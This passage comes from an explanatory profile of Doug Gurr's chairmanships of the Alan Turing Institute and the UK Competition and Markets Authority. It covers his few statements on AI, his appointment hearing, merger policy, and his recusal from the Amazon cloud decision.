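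This review is probably the best evidence on Gurr's chairmanship, because it did not come from the institute, a minister or an unhappy employee. Reviewers had criticised the governance in 2024, and two years later, under the same chair, a second panel still wanted it strengthened. The finding on strategy is harder to hold against him. The institute had spent two years reorganising around health, the environment and security when the government told it to put defence first. Nine months later, the panel assessed it against something close to the new priority. UKRI also funds the institute and answers to Kyle's former department, so it was not a neutral judge of what the mission should be.

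In February 2026 the institute announced that George Williamson would become chief executive in May. He took over from Mark Girolami, who had filled the post temporarily, and came from His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which develops technology for national security. Vanessa Lawrence, previously one of two deputy chairs, succeeded Gurr as interim chair. Applications for the permanent chair's post closed on 27 July. The institute does not appear to have named anyone by early December, so Lawrence would still be interim chair.

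By then the institute's standing had improved somewhat. A review reported on 30 November found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The restructuring that Gurr's board oversaw may have contributed, as may the people who replaced him and Innes.

### What Gurr has said about AI

Gurr chaired the national AI institute for almost four years but has left few public statements about AI itself. When Innes was appointed in 2023, he said she was joining at "a pivotal time for the development and regulation" of the field. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) he again called the period "pivotal", and noted that a new government had brought new priorities for science and technology. He did not say in either remark what he thought the regulation should be. He said a little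 more about national capability in the August 2025 letter to staff, where he accepted that the institute should do more for defence while continuing other work.

He made his most specific remarks, on AI as an office tool, to the Business and Trade Committee in February 2026. Sarah Edwards asked whether the CMA had enough staff to take on very large companies. Gurr said that a regulator should not start by asking for a bigger budget, and that the CMA had an "impressive, capable AI team". He saw two uses for the team's work. The first was to bring consumers' views into decisions, since consumers, unlike businesses, mostly have no trade bodies to speak for them. The CMA's investigation of vets had drawn more than 50,000 responses, far more than a small team could easily read. The second was to gather evidence, for example of bid rigging, in which companies that should be competing for a contract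 agree beforehand who will win.

He gave no figures for the time or money saved. Edwards then asked whether the CMA's estimate of three or four market investigations a year already assumed the use of AI. Gurr suspected that it reflected current capacity and offered to confirm this in writing. He thought the CMA could do more, partly because investigations might not need to be done "quite as exhaustively or quite as rigorously", a change that would save time with or without AI.

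Gurr does not discuss AI safety in any of these statements. He does not mention the misuse of AI systems, their errors or the possibility of losing control of them, or say whether the most capable models need rules of their own. The institute's researchers have published a good deal on AI ethics and safety, but their work is not evidence of what Gurr believed.

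## Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority since 2025

Gurr had chaired the Alan Turing Institute for two and a half years when the government also made him interim chair of the CMA. Sarah Cardell, the chief executive, runs the organisation, which has roughly 1,100 staff. Gurr leads the board, which sets the CMA's strategy and chooses some of its cases, but he takes no part in many of the decisions the CMA is best known for.

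| Decision | Who makes it | Gurr's part |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and annual plan | The board | Chairs the board |
| In-depth merger and market investigations | A group drawn from an independent panel | None |
| Which digital firms to investigate | The board | Chairs the board unless he steps aside |
| Individual digital cases | Committees made up mostly of non-executives | Chairs the board that gives them a steer |

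CMA staff review mergers first and send those that raise concerns to a second stage, called phase 2, where panel members decide the outcome. Gurr told the Business and Trade Committee that the law bars him from any involvement in those decisions.

The digital cases come under a 2024 Act that took effect in January 2025. It lets the CMA give a firm strategic market status (SMS) for a particular digital activity if the firm has "substantial and entrenched market power" in that activity and sales above £1bn in the UK or £25bn worldwide. The CMA does not need to find wrongdoing. For five years after designating a firm, the CMA can impose rules on its conduct. Gurr said he had never sat on the committees that handle these cases, though nothing currently prevented him.

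### How Gurr replaced Marcus Bokkerink

Gurr's predecessor, Marcus Bokkerink, came from the Boston Consulting Group and had been chair since September 2022. On 21 January 2025 the UK government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) announced that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had "accepted" Bokkerink's resignation. City AM's *Former Amazon boss to keep CMA chair* describes him as "effectively ousted". The official announcement did not criticise him and credited him with delivering all five of his priorities. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) gave the reason for the change as a "fresh strategic vision" in support of economic growth.

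Ministers had just told the leading regulators to remove barriers to business, and Reynolds wanted "pro-business decisions" from them. The CMA had a reputation for toughness. In 2023 it blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard and approved the deal only after Microsoft changed the terms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the UK "bad for business" (Yan, 2026, *Former Amazon Boss Takes Charge of UK Antitrust Strategy*).

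Some campaigners feared that Gurr's appointment would mean gentler treatment of large technology firms. The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, urged the CMA to "stay the course" on cloud computing, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Former Amazon boss joins CMA board in midst of cloud market investigation*. The CMA was a week from publishing provisional findings on the cloud market, in which Amazon was one of the leaders. As he left, Bokkerink warned against a CMA vulnerable to "short term expediency or vested interests".

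Later that year the government issued a strategic steer, which sets out priorities for the CMA to consider but does not decide individual cases. The steer described growth as the "overriding national priority". The CMA began a programme to improve the "4Ps" (pace, predictability, proportionality and process), and attracting investment is one of the five objectives in its strategy for 2026 to 2029.

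### Growth as a constrained optimisation problem

Gurr's testimony of 24 February 2026 is still the fullest public account of what he wants the CMA to do. He began by saying that UK business investment had been the lowest in the G7 for each of the last 15 years. Companies invest over 10 to 30 years, and they "wait and see" if they can't predict the rules over that time. He concluded that a regulator can raise investment by being clear and quick, without loosening any rule. Delay alone costs companies money in advisers' fees and postponed deals.

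Alison Griffiths, a committee member, pointed out that UK financial technology attracts more inward investment than any country's except China's and America's, under the same legal system as every other sector. This is evidence against the idea that regulation in general is the main cause of low investment. Gurr partly credited the sector's investment to open banking, a CMA initiative that gave new firms access to banks' data, and wanted to open up data in other markets too. He also wanted small firms to have a better chance of winning government contracts, on which central government spent £385bn in a year. The CMA published a paper on public procurement in September 2026.

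Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked what Gurr would do about an investment that left a market with fewer competitors. Gurr called this a "constrained optimisation problem". He said the CMA should seek as much investment as possible, subject to two "absolute constraints": no reduction in competition and no harm to consumers.

Suppose three firms sell hospital beds in the UK, and the largest wants to buy the second largest. It promises to build a £200m factory, but the CMA expects prices to rise by 5% because hospitals would have only two suppliers left. The deal breaks both constraints, so under Gurr's rule the CMA would block it, even if the factory were worth £2bn. Now suppose the buyer agrees to sell the second firm's UK bed business to a newcomer, and would still build a smaller factory for £120m. Hospitals would keep three suppliers and prices need not rise. The rule would then favour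 approving the deal on this condition, because blocking it would mean no factory.

In practice the 5% is a forecast. If the CMA saw a one in three chance of a price rise, the rule would not settle whether the deal broke a constraint. Someone keen on investment could demand stronger proof of harm and still claim to be following the rule. Later in the hearing, Gurr also said that the steer sets the "appropriate weighting" of growth and consumer protection, but he did not reconcile this with an absolute constraint. With a weighting, enough growth can make up for some harm, which an absolute constraint does not allow.

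Byrne's hardest example was a company that buys hundreds of small firms to remove future rivals, with no single purchase large enough to trigger a merger review. Gurr replied with the same rule but did not explain how the CMA would apply it to deals outside its merger powers. His own preferred example was an investor who brings a new competitor into the market, a case in which the two aims do not conflict.

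Yuan Yang, an MP on the Treasury Committee, asked whether Gurr's rule assumed that existing levels of competition and consumer protection were good enough. Gurr said they were not, and that he wanted the CMA to do more, most of all on consumer protection.

### Independence under a strategic steer

Gurr said that courts, politicians or independent experts can decide cases like the CMA's, and that experts are best because they are quicker and more predictable. But he thought an elected government should set the framework. Without government guidance, he argued, a regulator has to invent its own priorities and is accountable to nobody for them. He said no one had interfered in any individual decision during his 12 months as interim chair.

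This may well be true, but ministers who can replace the chair have less need to interfere in cases. When the MP Joshua Reynolds quoted Bokkerink's warning, Gurr said he could not speak for his predecessor.

The government was by then consulting on abolishing the independent panel that decides phase 2 cases. Gurr and his board welcomed the proposal. He said the panel system was slow, confused foreign companies, and left a "broken link of accountability", because neither the government's steer nor Parliament's scrutiny of the board applied to the people deciding the cases. He wanted a system like the one for digital markets, with independent experts who have to take the steer into account.

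Charlie Maynard thought this was hard to reconcile with Gurr's defence of independence, and said that several leading law firms had questioned the change. Repairing the link as Gurr wanted would give ministers more influence over how the experts decide, even if nobody tells the experts what to decide in a particular case. According to Macfarlanes, the CMA's formal response on 10 March backed most of the proposals but opposed requiring ministers to approve changes to its main guidance. It is unclear how far the government has taken the plan since.

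### The committee's verdict

Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, had named Gurr as his preferred candidate the day before the hearing. The committee's *Pre-appointment hearing with the Government's preferred candidate* (2026), published on 26 February, found that Gurr had the "professional competence and independence" to be appointed. But it objected that he was the only candidate under consideration, which it called "not the hallmark of a robust recruitment process" (quoted in openDemocracy's *Nothing to see here*).

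Justin Basini, the CMA board's senior independent director, was one of the three members of the selection panel and had worked with Gurr for a year. The government called the recruitment an "open competition", which could still be accurate if others applied but were ruled out earlier in the process. The department rejected the criticisms and declined to tell openDemocracy whether there had been another candidate.

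The committee also recommended several ways to reduce the risks. It wanted ministers to:

- state in the steer that growth must not come from market concentration that weakens competition or hurts consumers
- reaffirm the CMA's independence in individual decisions
- make clear that they expected rigorous use of the 2024 Act
- reconsider whether two days a week was enough for the job
- consider requiring Gurr to step aside from any decision on designating Amazon.

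Byrne told Yan that Gurr had the experience and brainpower for the job but "came with a number of risks".

A committee can't veto an appointment, but ministers are supposed to consider its views first. They confirmed Gurr on 27 February, the day after the report came out. Kyle's formal reply to the committee was dated 24 March, according to the committee's record of the letter. Macfarlanes thought the government was unlikely to amend the steer, since it normally issues only one in each parliament.

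### Merger decisions

Byrne complained at the hearing that the CMA had blocked no mergers in the past year, for the first time since 2017. Gurr replied that it had blocked one in 2024, none in 2025 and one in January 2026, and that such small numbers naturally vary. The merger blocked in January was the caterer Aramark's purchase of Entier. Macfarlanes adds that in September 2025 the CMA also reconfirmed its 2024 decision to block a deal between the betting firms Spreadex and Sporting Index.

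Gurr is right about the small numbers. If the CMA blocks an average of one merger a year, it would block none in more than a third of years by chance alone. But Macfarlanes also found that the CMA opened fewer first-stage merger cases in the financial year to March 2026 than in any other year under the current system, and sent a near-record low number to phase 2. Chance is a less likely explanation for these figures because the counts are larger.

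Gurr put the low numbers down to fewer deals, and expected more in 2026. That is probably part of the reason, but the CMA also has some choice over which mergers it investigates. Companies do not have to notify it of most mergers, and it can call in those it has concerns about, as it did with Amazon's stake in Deliveroo. Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist, told Yan that the CMA had been "the best competition authority in the world" until a few years ago. The Grocer, by contrast, noted the "timely completion" of the food manufacturer Greencore's merger with Bakkavor. Gurr decided none of these cases, so they are better evidence about the CMA under the new steer than about his own judgement.

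### Apple and Google

The CMA made its first three Strategic Market Status designations in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*. They covered Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. For the mobile platforms, the CMA then proposed to accept voluntary commitments, including fair ranking of apps in the two companies' stores, instead of imposing binding rules.

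Byrne called these commitments "legally meaningless", and another member, John Cooper, worried that regulators were becoming "paper tigers". Gurr answered that the commitments would bring results within months, and that if they failed, the CMA would go "straight in there with conduct requirements". He also took it as a good sign that neither company had appealed against its designation. That may be right, but a company has less reason to appeal while designation places little burden on it.

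The CMA had planned for its digital markets unit to have 200 staff, but a freedom of information request cited by Macfarlanes showed that it had 62, which was 16% fewer than when the Act took effect.

Newspaper publishers wanted fair payment from Google for their work, and Cooper, whose wife works for Associated Newspapers, complained that the CMA had put this off for at least a year. In early June 2026, an Indian Express headline carried by NewsNow's *Competition and Markets Authority news* reported that the UK had ordered Google to credit sources better in AI search and let publishers opt out. This supports Gurr's claim that the CMA would use binding powers, although the headline does not mention payment.

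### Amazon, Microsoft and the cloud decision

Gurr's past at Amazon mattered most in the CMA's work on cloud services. Four independent panel members had been investigating the market since October 2023, and Gurr had no role in their work. In July 2025 they concluded that Amazon and Microsoft, each with up to 40% of UK spending, both had significant market power. Charges called egress fees made it expensive for customers to move data out, and using several providers at once was technically difficult. The group recommended that the CMA prioritise strategic market status investigations into both companies, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*.

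That left the decision to Gurr's board. At the hearing Byrne asked several times whether Gurr would step aside from a decision on designating Amazon. Gurr said the CMA would take it "case by case", and that all the advice he had received so far had found no reason for him to step aside. Byrne told him that the perception would be a problem. Eight days later, on 4 March, Gurr wrote to the committee that he would step aside from that month's decision on cloud services to avoid a perceived conflict, according to MLex's *Gurr to step aside from UK cloud market probe decision* (2026). The MPs' questions probably changed his mind.

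The board met on 25 March with Basini in the chair and announced on 31 March that it would not open an SMS investigation into Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. Instead it relied on steps that the two companies had offered after talks with the CMA, and planned to review progress in six months. Both would let UK customers move their data out free of charge for 180 days when switching provider, up from 90 days at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft. They would also charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer was using at the same time, and would connect their data centres directly. Customers' contracts would include the rights on fees, but the CMA could not enforce them as it could a conduct requirement.

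The board decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, which includes Windows, Word and Teams. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of this software than customers of its own cloud, so the software is more expensive to run on their clouds. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Microsoft had made no material progress on this problem. The board also thought the case was urgent because Microsoft was building AI into its office programs.

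There was a good argument for putting Microsoft first, because it had done the least about the problem that most directly affected its rivals. But the decision suited Amazon, which avoided an investigation of its own and stands to gain if the CMA makes Microsoft change its prices. Computer Weekly wrote that Amazon had "escaped". Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called the outcome a surprise and asked whether the CMA was underusing its new powers.

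Gurr stepped aside and did not chair the discussion, so nobody can fairly attribute the result to his vote. But he had chaired the board for most of the eight months in which the CMA negotiated with Amazon, and had helped set the strategy of seeking cooperation before using formal powers. The director who took his place had also helped select Gurr. There is no evidence that any of this affected the decision.

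Some critics objected to Gurr's appointment itself, a concern that stepping aside from one decision could not address. Amber Darr, a competition law lecturer at Manchester, told Yan that the appointment signalled to large technology firms that "we will go easy on you". But she also called Gurr "emblematic" of changes the government had already made to the CMA, which suggests that another chair might have made little difference.

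### The CMA's work since then

In October 2026 the CMA reported on the cloud commitments and said Amazon and Microsoft could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It is unclear whether Gurr took part in that review. On 19 November the CMA asked cloud developers for evidence on two of the technologies they use to control access and run applications. By early December it had not opened an SMS investigation into Amazon.

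The Microsoft case has moved faster. The CMA opened it on 14 May, and 25 organisations had backed designation by late June, according to Adshead (2026) in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*. On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate the company. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that the proposal covers five digital activities and that later action could address cloud licensing and AI features. The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to decide.

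The CMA has also followed through on Gurr's promise to do more for consumers. In November 2025 it began enforcement against eight businesses under its new powers. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 such investigations, and that since April it had imposed more than £11.8m in fines and ordered over £2.3m in redress. Gurr had told MPs that the CMA might look into dentistry, and in March 2026 it began a study of private dental services. *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* (Cardell, 2026) reported in November that patients often could not make well-informed choices, and that dental businesses' targets and incentives might not serve patients well.
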